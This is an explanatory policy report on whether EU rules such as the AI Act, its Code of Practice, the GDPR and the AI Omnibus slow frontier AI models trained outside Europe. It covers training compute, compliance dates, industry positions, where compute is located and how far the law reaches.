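# Does European AI regulation slow frontier AI development when the models are trained outside Europe?

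## The question and the background needed to answer it

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capabilities are at or near the highest reached at the time. The company that trains it is its developer ("provider" in EU law). The leading developers are mostly American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and they train their frontier models almost entirely outside Europe. People in the European Union and the United Kingdom still use these models, and a growing body of European law governs how developers may offer them there.

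Critics hold that this law slows AI down. CERRE's *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2026), a study from a Brussels think tank, summarizes the wider dispute over EU regulation. Some people blame it for costs that discourage investment and slow technological development, while others see it as a way to create markets, build trust in new technologies and shape global standards. Most of this argument concerns Europe's own economy. Whether European rules slow the development of frontier models trained elsewhere is a narrower question, and the answer depends on which step of development a rule delays.

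### How developers make a frontier model

To build a frontier model, a developer first decides how large a training run it wants, then buys chips or reserves them from a cloud company, often a year or more before the run. The developer or the cloud company must also find buildings and electricity for the chips. Meanwhile, researchers train small models to predict how a large one will perform, and use the results to choose the large model's design and training data.

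The next stage is pre-training. The model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Thousands of chips process an enormous amount of text and code. At each step the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months. Data protection and copyright law affect this stage more than any other, because this is when the developer decides which texts to train on.

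A pre-trained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer first trains it on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, such as solving mathematical problems or writing software, and an automatic checker or a second model scores the attempts. The training program then adjusts the model to make the approaches that led to high scores more likely. Reinforcement learning has grown from a small part of the computing budget to a considerable one.

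As soon as the model works, the developer's staff can use it without launching it in any country. Internal use means a developer's own use of a model it has not released, including to write code, generate training data and run experiments for the next model. Testing overlaps with internal use. Staff and outside experts measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities, and try to make it misbehave. The developer can then release the model through an app, through a paid interface for programmers, or as a file of parameters that anyone can download. It can open access to the app and the paid interface country by country.

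A developer can start its next training run once it has free chips, a finished design and prepared data, even if its previous model hasn't reached every market. Developers usually move the chips that trained that model to new experiments well before it launches.

According to the guidelines quoted by PPC Land (2025), a marketing trade site, the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run" and includes everything the same developer does to the model afterwards. The planning and small trial runs come before the lifecycle begins. Whether the duties attached to the lifecycle bind a developer that trains outside Europe depends chiefly on whether it places the model on the EU market.

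### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. (FLOP per second, which looks similar, measures the speed of a chip.) For pre-training, engineers use a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for every token of training data, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³, or roughly 10²⁵, floating-point operations (FLOP). One Nvidia H100 chip, the usual standard of comparison for computing capacity, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak in the number format common in training. If a run achieves 40% of that peak, 10,000 of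 these chips would train the model in about 29 days.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that, under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) is presumed to be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the class with the strictest rules. For models that generate language, or turn text into images or video, the threshold for counting as general-purpose at all is roughly 10²³ FLOP. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but chose it because developers can estimate it fairly easily. A developer can contest the systemic-risk label with evidence such as benchmark results.

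The legal count leaves out much of the compute a developer uses. Under the rules listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), a developer's estimate must be accurate to within 30%. It includes the compute for generating synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards. It excludes failed experiments, research-only runs, evaluations and the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers in reinforcement learning. A developer's total research compute can therefore be much larger than the number it reports for any one model, and a rule could in principle slow the research without affecting the reported run.

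### The European rules and their dates

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the United Kingdom kept a similar version after leaving the EU. Anyone who handles personal data needs a legal ground for doing so, must use the data only for a stated purpose, and may collect only what that purpose requires. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, an essay hostile to the current rules, observes that these principles make it hard to justify collecting everything. Web pages and social media posts are full of personal data, so the GDPR is relevant to what goes into pre-training.

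The Digital Markets Act is a competition law for the largest platforms. The Commission designates their owners, including Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as "gatekeepers". Gatekeepers must let rival products work with some of their own, may not favour their own services in rankings, and need the user's consent before combining personal data from separate services. The law has no chapter on AI training and is relevant mainly when a gatekeeper builds a model into a phone, a search engine or a messaging app.

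The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on AI and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of it regulates how AI is used. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, it bans nine practices, including social scoring, and places strict duties on high-risk uses such as sorting job applications or scoring exams. Chapter V covers general-purpose models. According to Silicon Continent, the member states' governments were one week from finishing their draft when ChatGPT appeared, and lawmakers then added rules for these models to a nearly complete text.

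Under Chapter V of the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and intrusion. These risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

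The Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out concrete measures for meeting these duties, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a developer signs. Developers that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, and they can expect more questions from the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI.

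| Date | What applies from then on |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers that place new general-purpose models on the EU market |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission powers to enforce those duties, including fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) |
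| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products (originally August 2027) |

The last two dates come from the AI Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It did not give frontier developers more time, although press and business often describe it as a postponement of the AI Act. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) points out that the deferral covers only Chapter III, the part on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gave the dates 2025, 2026 and 2027 for general-purpose models a year before the Omnibus, and all three still stand. In mid-2025 CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, thought it most probable that the duties for these models would also slip by 12 to 24 months. The Omnibus widened the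 AI Office's supervision to include certain AI systems that model developers build on their own models. Amendments to the GDPR, proposed in the same package, were still under negotiation in July 2026.

Since August 2026 the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The often-cited figure of 7% applies to prohibited practices (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August 2026. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, and an open letter in which civil society groups urged the EU to move beyond questions to evaluations,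 market removal and fines. The Commission could not impose a penalty under Chapter V before August 2026, so if the chapter slowed anyone before then, it did so through the cost of compliance or through caution.

### Three outcomes that the word "slow" covers

A rule can act on any of the stages, and the result differs accordingly.

Release delay is the time between a model's availability in the United States and its availability in the EU or the UK. It can be measured in days if the same model is compared in the same form of access. A model that is never released in Europe counts as a non-release, not a delay. Measuring a rule's effect on the release date would require knowing when the same developer would have opened access in Europe without the rule. Nobody can observe that date, so the American launch date is used as an imperfect substitute. Companies also stagger launches because of languages,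 server capacity or expected demand, in which case the gap overstates the rule's effect. The gap can also understate the effect, since a developer that holds a model back everywhere until its European paperwork is ready shows a gap of zero.

Frontier delay is the time by which the most capable model in the world arrives later than it would have without the rule. The comparison here is with a whole world that lacks the rule, which makes it much harder to estimate. Researchers have to approximate it from trends in capability and compute, or from evidence that a developer postponed or shrank a particular run. Competition between developers complicates matters further. Suppose that Tᵢ is the date on which developer i reaches a given level of capability. The frontier reaches that level on the earliest of these dates, so that

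frontier delay = min Tᵢ (with the rule) − min Tᵢ (without the rule)

In a hypothetical case, developer X would reach the level on 1 June and developer Y on 1 July. A rule that delays X by 84 days and does not affect Y would delay the frontier by only 30 days, because Y would then reach the level first. If the rule delayed both developers by 84 days, it would delay the frontier by the full 84 days.

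The third outcome is that training changes in content but not in speed. A developer may drop a set of data, keep better records, run additional tests or tighten security, and still start and finish its runs on the planned dates. *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the social network X agreed to stop using EU users' public posts to train its model Grok after the Irish regulator, the Data Protection Commission, took it to court. This outcome is measured by listing how the actual run differed from the planned one and checking that the dates and the compute did not change. The check is needed because, if the missing data make the model worse and the developer needs another two months to make up for it, the change in content has become a delay for that developer, and possibly for the frontier.

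### An invented timeline of two models

Suppose an American developer trains Model A and then Model B. A European rule requires it to complete an assessment before offering Model A in the EU, and the assessment would finish ten weeks after the scheduled American launch. All the numbers are invented, and weeks are numbered from the start of Model A's pre-training.

| Event | Without the rule | With the rule |
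|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of Model A starts | Week 0 | Week 0 |
| Post-training of Model A starts | Week 14 | Week 14 |
| Internal use of Model A starts | Week 20 | Week 20 |
| Release of Model A in the United States | Week 28 | Week 28 |
| Release of Model A in the EU | Week 28 | Week 38 |
| Pre-training of Model B starts | Week 30 | Week 30 |
| Release of Model B in the United States | Week 58 | Week 58 |

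In this example, the rule delays Model A's release in Europe by ten weeks but does not delay frontier development. The developer starts pre-training Model B on the same day with or without the rule, eight weeks before Europeans get Model A. Its staff can use Model A from week 20 in both cases.

A delay in Europe can also slow the frontier, but anyone who claims that a European rule does this has to show how. If writing the European assessment takes engineers away from preparing Model B, its pre-training might begin in week 32 and its release might move to week 60. The frontier would then lose at most two weeks, and fewer if a competitor reached the same level first. Ten weeks without European sales of Model A would also leave the developer less to spend on chips. This would hardly affect Model B, because the developer reserved capacity for it long before, but a later training run might be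 smaller. The developer could also decide to delay Model A worldwide, which would move the American date in the table as well. In all these cases, the length of the delay in Europe is a poor guide to how much time or capability the frontier loses.

### Who holds which position

Meta criticized the rules most strongly. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports the statement of 18 July 2025 in which Joel Kaplan, Meta's Chief Global Affairs Officer, refused to sign the Code. He objected to legal uncertainties and to measures that he said go far beyond the AI Act, and warned that the over-reach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe". He also spoke of European companies that want to build on such models, but did not claim that a training run in the United States would start later or take longer. Read literally, his warning is a prediction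 of release delays and of trouble for the few developers that train in Europe.

European companies made a similar complaint two weeks earlier. In an open letter, which RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* quotes at length, some 45 to 50 of them asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" before key obligations took effect. The signatories included Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and Mercedes-Benz, as well as Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which train their own models. According to The Sun's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules*, the pause was to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The signatories accepted the aims of the law but criticised "unclear, overlapping, and increasingly complex" regulation, which they thought would endanger "the development of European champions" and the ability of industry to deploy AI at scale.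 Again the worry is about Europe's competitive position, which could weaken even if American developers do not slow down.

The CCIA, a trade association for large US technology firms, had put the matter more broadly in June 2025, when its European head, Daniel Friedlaender, said in a statement quoted by Jackson that "Europe cannot lead on AI with one foot on the brake." The Commission rejected all these requests, and its spokesperson said "there is no stopping the clock". The consumer organisation BEUC disputed that late products are a loss. Its spokesperson, Sébastien Pant, argued that consumers "are not missing out" if a company cannot guarantee that a product respects the law. He and Friedlaender disagree about how much a release delay matters, but one can determine how long the delay is without resolving that disagreement.

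Silicon Continent goes further than the companies and predicts that the AI Act and the GDPR together will make Europe miss the AI transformation. Its main example is an American entrepreneur who builds teaching software and would not enter the European market because the AI Act treats such software as high-risk. This example concerns how AI is used, and the part of the law it involves applies only from December 2027. The essay also reports that US companies produced 40 large foundation models in the previous year, compared with 15 from China and three from the EU. Those models came out before the duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so the AI Act could have contributed to the gap only if developers were anticipating it. The GDPR had already been in place for years and may have contributed.

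Other scholars doubt that regulation explains the gap. Anu Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that more basic features of the American legal and technological system account for the success of US technology companies. In a shorter essay on the same work, Bradford points to Europe's market divided by language and national law, growing companies' difficulty in raising large sums, bankruptcy rules that punish failure, immigration policy that does little to attract foreign talent, and rigid labour markets. The EU has much catching up to do, she writes, "but abandoning digital regulation is not what will get it there".

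Bradford argues persuasively that regulation cannot be the only reason Europe has so few large technology companies. Her essay is weaker evidence that regulation plays no part, since it names causes without measuring how much each contributes. It also settles little about frontier models trained in the United States, which are not its subject. But she observes that Meta, Google, Apple and Microsoft adopted the GDPR as their worldwide privacy standard to avoid working under several at once. She calls this spread of EU rules beyond Europe the Brussels effect, and through it a European rule might change how models are trained in California even where no European court could demand it.

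The remaining position is that the rules hardly affect frontier development, which people tend to imply by their conduct. According to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI code of practice citing legal uncertainty*, OpenAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code that Meta rejected, and regarded it as a workable way to meet the EU's rules and grow in the region. The Commission describes the documentation duties as "proportionate". The text of the law also gives reasons to think the burden is light. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Developers of older models need not retrain them to comply if they justify in their documentation that retraining is technically or economically infeasible.

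Other provisions, however, can apply during training. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of when it can reasonably foresee that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before the run ends. For models with systemic risk, the duty to assess and reduce risks covers the whole lifecycle, from the first day of pre-training. OpenAI's signature suggests that one large developer expected to be able to work under these terms, but it doesn't show how many engineers or how much compute they would require.

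## Check where frontier models are trained

Almost everyone in this dispute assumes that developers train frontier models outside Europe. This is very probably true, but most of the evidence is indirect. Developers do not routinely disclose which data centre they used to train each model, so outsiders have to infer this from where the chips are, who uses them, and which sites are large enough for a frontier training run.

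### Location, ownership, use and purpose

A statistic about a country's AI compute can describe where the chips are located, who owns them, who uses them, or whether they are used to train models or to answer users' requests. For example, an American cloud company may own a chip in Norway and rent it to a developer in San Francisco, which uses it to answer questions from people in Germany. That chip is European by location but American by ownership and use, and it is not used for training.

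The newest estimate of where AI compute is located comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks chips, data centres and models. Using customs records, Epoch estimated in October 2026 that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. *Compute Forecast* (2026), from Europe 2031, a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, assumes a European share of roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. Based on a list of known AI data centres of 10 megawatts (MW) or more, it projects about 2 gigawatts (GW) of capacity in Europe by the end of 2026. If companies and governments build most of what they have announced, it projects that Europe's share would rise to 8% in 2028 and fall back to slightly above 5% in 2031. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report by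 Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts the share of the EU alone below 5%.

China's share of computing capacity depends on the unit. Europe 2031 puts it at about 11% by electric power, but it is only about 5% in H100-equivalents, which measure capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. The shares differ because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. The choice of unit hardly affects a comparison between Europe and the United States, since both use the same hardware. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the known Chinese clusters as a lower bound on China's capacity.

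Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, regardless of where it was located. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which excludes smuggled chips.

The companies that train frontier models often rent the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The medians total 6.1 million, a little under 40% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then running worldwide.

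Even these chips are used for other work much of the time. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve users and the other half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a final frontier training run uses a small share of the world's chips, and in principle those chips could be anywhere with enough capacity.

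Charts of training compute by country don't establish where models were trained either. The chart in Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* assigns nearly all the compute to the United States and China, but it sorts models by the countries associated with them, so it would look the same if an American developer had trained its model in Portugal.

### The largest sites

A frontier training run needs a very large number of chips that can work together, so a list of the largest sites is better evidence than national totals. The figures below come from the late November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's data centre table. IT power is the electricity available to the computers, excluding cooling. The last row is an operational European site, described in Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway*.

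| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne | 473 | below 637,000 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | below 473 | 637,000 |
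| Øvrebø, Norway | CoreWeave | 42 | 51,000 |

New Carlisle has more power than Colossus 2 but less compute, because the two sites use different chips. The order also changes quickly. In what appears to be a later edition of Epoch AI's table, which lists 99 sites instead of 96, Colossus 2 is first on both measures, at 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. No European site is in the top five on either measure in the November edition. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres appear to hold less compute combined than New Carlisle.

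### How Epoch measures a data centre

Epoch's staff find sites through company announcements, news reports and older databases, then study satellite images and building permits. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how they get from a photograph to a number of chips. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the size and number of the cooling units on the roof or beside the building indicate how much power the computers can draw:

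IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Staff then divide the IT power by the power one chip needs, with an allowance for the rest of the server. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time. They check their work against permits for backup generators and statements by the company. For Stargate Abilene, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147.

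About 80% of the power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the estimate is 1,000 MW, the true value could easily be 720 or 1,400 MW. Errors of this size could change the order of the largest sites in the table, but they couldn't make a 42 MW site in Norway comparable to Colossus 2. Some errors are larger. Epoch once mistook the condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is impossible for a building of that size.

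Missing sites are a bigger problem for estimates of national shares. In December 2026 Epoch estimated that its table covered 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are American, although Epoch sets a lower size threshold abroad. The missing sites are probably mostly smaller ones, since a gigawatt campus is hard to hide from satellites. The method is weakest at identifying a site's tenant, which matters most here, because satellite images don't show who the tenant is and rental contracts are often secret.

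Customs data record chips crossing borders, so they include chips bound for small sites, but they leave out smuggled chips. Two countries' records can also disagree. For 2024–25, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

### Why 5% of the world's compute does not amount to a frontier site

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. A 5% share of that is 800,000, which on paper is about half of what OpenAI had.

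Developers do not publish the size or length of their frontier training runs, so this example assumes a run that uses 400,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, or 36 million chip-days. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, that is about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 120 times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. The next table shows how long the same run would take at sites of different sizes. The last two sizes come from *Built for Purpose* (Sieker, 2025), a brief on the EU's plans for public computing centres. The EU intends its "AI Factories" to have up to 25,000 H100-equivalents each, and its later "gigafactories" four times as many.

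| Site | H100-equivalents | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| All of Europe's compute in one place (imaginary) | 800,000 | 45 days |
| CoreWeave's site in Norway | 51,000 | nearly 2 years |
| One EU gigafactory (planned) | 100,000 | 1 year |
| One EU AI Factory at full size | 25,000 | 4 years |

Europe's chips could complete the assumed frontier run in six weeks if they were all at one site. At any single existing or planned site in the table, the model would be out of date before it was finished. An AI Factory at full size could pass the training-compute threshold for the AI Act's strictest class in about 12 days. Europe can therefore train models in that class, but with far less compute than the assumed frontier run would use.

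Electricity figures are consistent with this. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) estimates that the largest training runs of mid-2025 drew well over 100 MW and projects that they will reach 5 GW or more by 2030. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a 100 MW data centre as large, "but no longer frontier-training scale".

The known training runs in Europe were much smaller. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, which its developers trained in Munich between 24 March and 13 May 2026 on up to 512 Nvidia B200 chips, using about 253,000 chip-hours. If one B200 does the work of 2.5 H100s, that is about 26,000 H100-days, less than a thousandth of the assumed frontier run. The Swiss model Apertus was trained on Alps, a public supercomputer. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026),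 the engineers first had to adapt the machine, which was meant for many kinds of science, to run a single job for months.

### What distributed training would change

Developers put so many chips in one place because the chips must constantly combine their corrections to the model. In the Munich cluster, each group of eight chips connects to the others at 3.2 terabits per second. Links between cities offer far less capacity per chip. Distributed training reduces the traffic, for example by letting each site work alone for many steps before merging results.

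In *Pooling Europe's compute*, a report for the research institute RAND, Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026) found that distributed training would make it substantially easier to get electricity for training in Europe. Grid operators commit power more readily to several smaller sites than to one multi-gigawatt campus, and the applications can go through several national queues at once. Distributed training would also be easier politically, because more countries would get a data centre. It adds no chips, but it could combine chips now in clusters too small for frontier work.

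RAND's report counts about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation in Europe at the beginning of 2026, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. By 2030, it expects about 3.2 million in Europe and at least 19.4 million in the United States. These figures are not comparable with Epoch's. RAND's total for the whole United States is smaller than Epoch's estimate for OpenAI alone, so it must cover a much narrower set of machines. On RAND's count, if every European chip were pooled with no loss of efficiency, the assumed training run would take just under ten months. Pooling would bring Europe closer to the frontier but not to it, and the chips' owners would have to stop serving their other customers during the run.

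American developers could use the same methods to spread one training run over sites in Texas and Norway. The model would then be trained both inside and outside Europe, but whether EU law applies depends mainly on where they offer it.

### Mistral, France and American capacity in Europe

The French developer Mistral is the obvious candidate for an exception. BeBeez reports that Mistral announced its first dedicated training cluster in France and formed a joint venture with the French investment bank Bpifrance, the Emirati fund MGX and Nvidia for a 1.4 GW campus outside Paris, which could be running by 2028. Mistral has also committed €1.2 billion to a cluster in Sweden. Interface, a European technology policy institute, says Mistral was attracted by Sweden's cheap and largely low-carbon electricity. These announcements concern future capacity and do not establish where Mistral trained the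 models it already sells.

The Paris campus would be large enough for a frontier training run by 2026 standards, but the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued for two more years, the record would be about eleven times higher. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect France's gigawatt projects to match, at best, what the leaders built years earlier.

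American developers have shown interest in Norway. In 2025 the data centre company Nscale, together with OpenAI and the Norwegian firm Aker, announced Stargate Norway near Narvik, with 230 MW and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* now lists Microsoft, not OpenAI, as the probable user. It projects 265,000 H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2026 but showed none in operation when Epoch last assessed the site. OpenAI may use CoreWeave's smaller Norwegian site, though Epoch marks this as speculative. Neither site has a publicly confirmed purpose, and both could be used to train models, run experiments or serve European customers.

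The evidence on where developers train their models is strongest for SpaceXAI, which at the end of 2025 had about 550,000 of its 600,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents in Memphis. Anthropic had around 500,000 at New Carlisle, less than half of its total, and rented the rest elsewhere from Amazon and Google. Google's own data centres are spread over many countries, so its total capacity is weak evidence of where it trains. No US developer has said that it trained a frontier model at a European site, and for most frontier models the developer has not named any site. The conclusion that US developers train on chips located in the United States is therefore an inference from capacity. This inference is strong for the largest runs, because no European site in operation appears to be big enough, but weaker for experiments and post-training, which can use smaller clusters.

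### Why Europe has so little compute

Andersson Lipcsey and Negele argue that Europe lags in frontier AI mainly because of a lack of European capital. They describe power, scattered chips and political coordination as further bottlenecks to gathering compute at one site.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value to investors of a 100 MW data centre over twelve years in ten countries and found that the time needed to get it running mattered more than any other cost factor. In the United States, a one-year delay would cost $543 million, or more than 5% of the project's value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. They estimate that it takes 24 months to get from project approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany, where the grid is among Europe's most congested. They call their conclusions tentative, and actual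 times vary widely from site to site.

The two findings are compatible. The Carnegie model assumes that a large technology company pays for the data centre with its own cash, so its results cannot reflect a shortage of capital. The model explains why a company with plenty of money would build in Texas before Frankfurt. RAND's ranking concerns the earlier problem that Europe has few such companies.

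Europe also has few customers that are large enough. The five large users in Epoch's estimates all belong to American companies. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises a data centre's value by about 8.5%, which is more than a year's delay lowers it. Investors have less reason to build in Europe without large developers to rent the chips, and the lack of chips makes it harder for such developers to emerge.

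Europe also spreads the AI sites it does build across member states for political reasons. Silicon Continent's *Should everyone get an AI industry* argues that each member state wants its own site because the EU has no large common budget for sharing the tax revenue from a single big site.

Regulation also contributes, but the best-documented part concerns building permits and grid connections. AI World, a site on European AI, argues that the AI Act and data rules would also burden a large European training project. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the effect against the other causes. Finland and Germany are both subject to the AI Act and GDPR, yet in the Carnegie model Finland is one of the most attractive of the ten countries and Germany is the least, which suggests that these rules are not decisive for data centres.

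The most common mistake at this step is to conclude that Europe's AI rules slow frontier AI from the fact that Europe has strict rules and hardly any frontier models. Europe's lag has several other causes, and even if the rules caused all of it, American developers could still train on schedule. Europe 2031 points out that chip makers already produce at close to full capacity, so more data centres in Europe probably wouldn't change the world's total compute. By the same reasoning, if a European rule deters a data centre in Germany, its chips will most likely go to another country, where a frontier developer can rent them. The world would lose compute time only if the European site could have had power sooner than the alternative site, which is unlikely in Germany if projects there take 18 months longer than in the United States.

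## Check whether European law applies to training done elsewhere

US developers very probably train their frontier models at home, so European rules can slow that work only if they apply to it there, or if a developer would lose its European business by ignoring them. The AI Act covers companies that offer a model or a product in the EU, whereas the GDPR depends mostly on whose data a company uses, and copyright law on where someone makes a copy. One therefore has to check whether each law covers a training run before asking what it requires.

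### The AI Act depends on the EU market

Article 2(1) lists the companies and people to whom the AI Act applies. In the amended text, reproduced in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 2*, these parts are relevant to a developer outside Europe:

- Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place general-purpose models or AI systems on the EU market, or put AI systems into service in the EU, wherever the companies are based.
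- Article 2(1)(b) covers companies and other bodies in the EU that use AI systems ("deployers").
- Article 2(1)(c) covers companies outside the EU if someone uses the output of their AI systems in the EU.

An AI system is a working product, such as a chatbot or a coding tool, that often combines a model with an interface and other software. The distinction between systems and models matters because only Article 2(1)(a) mentions models. The duties in Chapter V that concern training therefore depend on whether the developer has placed its model on the EU market. A developer does this when it first supplies the model there in the course of business, whether paid or free. Offering a download or a paid interface for programmers is enough. According to the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it before placing a model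 on the market.

Article 2(1)(a) of the AI Act covers companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever they are based, and does not mention where they train. Lawyers often call the Act extraterritorial, but it does not regulate data centres in Texas, and concluding that it does is the most common mistake at this step. If two developers train similar models in the same building in Texas and only one sells its model in France, Chapter V applies only to that developer. It would not apply to a model trained in Munich and offered only in the United States.

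### The research exemptions and Recital 97

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. This includes commercial work, since Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, extends the exemption to "product-oriented" research. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

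The exemption in Article 2(6) has no such end point, but it covers models and systems that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. A developer that hopes to sell a frontier model has another purpose, so it can seldom rely on this exemption for its main training runs.

It is less clear how much of a training run Article 2(8) exempts. In the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2026) lists planning and experiments, pre-training, and post-training as the usual stages before release, and concludes that the exemption could cover all of them or only some.

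Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own product and launches the product has also placed the model on the market, even if nobody can obtain the model separately. The recital exempts a company that uses its own model purely internally, provided that this use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Every current frontier model is likely to be in that category, so frontier developers probably cannot use the exception.

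Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts development, yet the Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins at pre-training, and some of the developer's duties begin with it. These positions are consistent if the duties depend on whether the developer plans to offer the model in the EU. A developer that never offers it there has no duties under Chapter V, but one that intends to must do certain things during training because it cannot do them afterwards. This reading is uncertain because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority.

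### Duties that begin during training

A developer's later work on its own model counts as part of that model's lifecycle, even after release. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) says this includes fine-tuning for specialised uses. Another company that modifies the model becomes the developer of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, but this threshold does not apply to the original developer.

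If a developer sells a model in the EU and keeps improving it in Texas through reinforcement learning, the AI Act's duties apply to that work because the model is already on the EU market. If the developer instead begins a new pre-training run, it starts a new model, which it may or may not offer in Europe. The more developers improve existing models rather than start new ones, the larger the share of their training the Act covers.

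Developers of models with systemic risk must also secure the physical infrastructure. The Commission lets them assess risk through a mixture of ongoing measures and more thorough checks at intervals and before important decisions. Developers can do most of this work during training, and they don't need an official's approval to start the next stage. The work could still delay a run if a developer had to improve security at a data centre before using it, or needed the same engineers for compliance and training.

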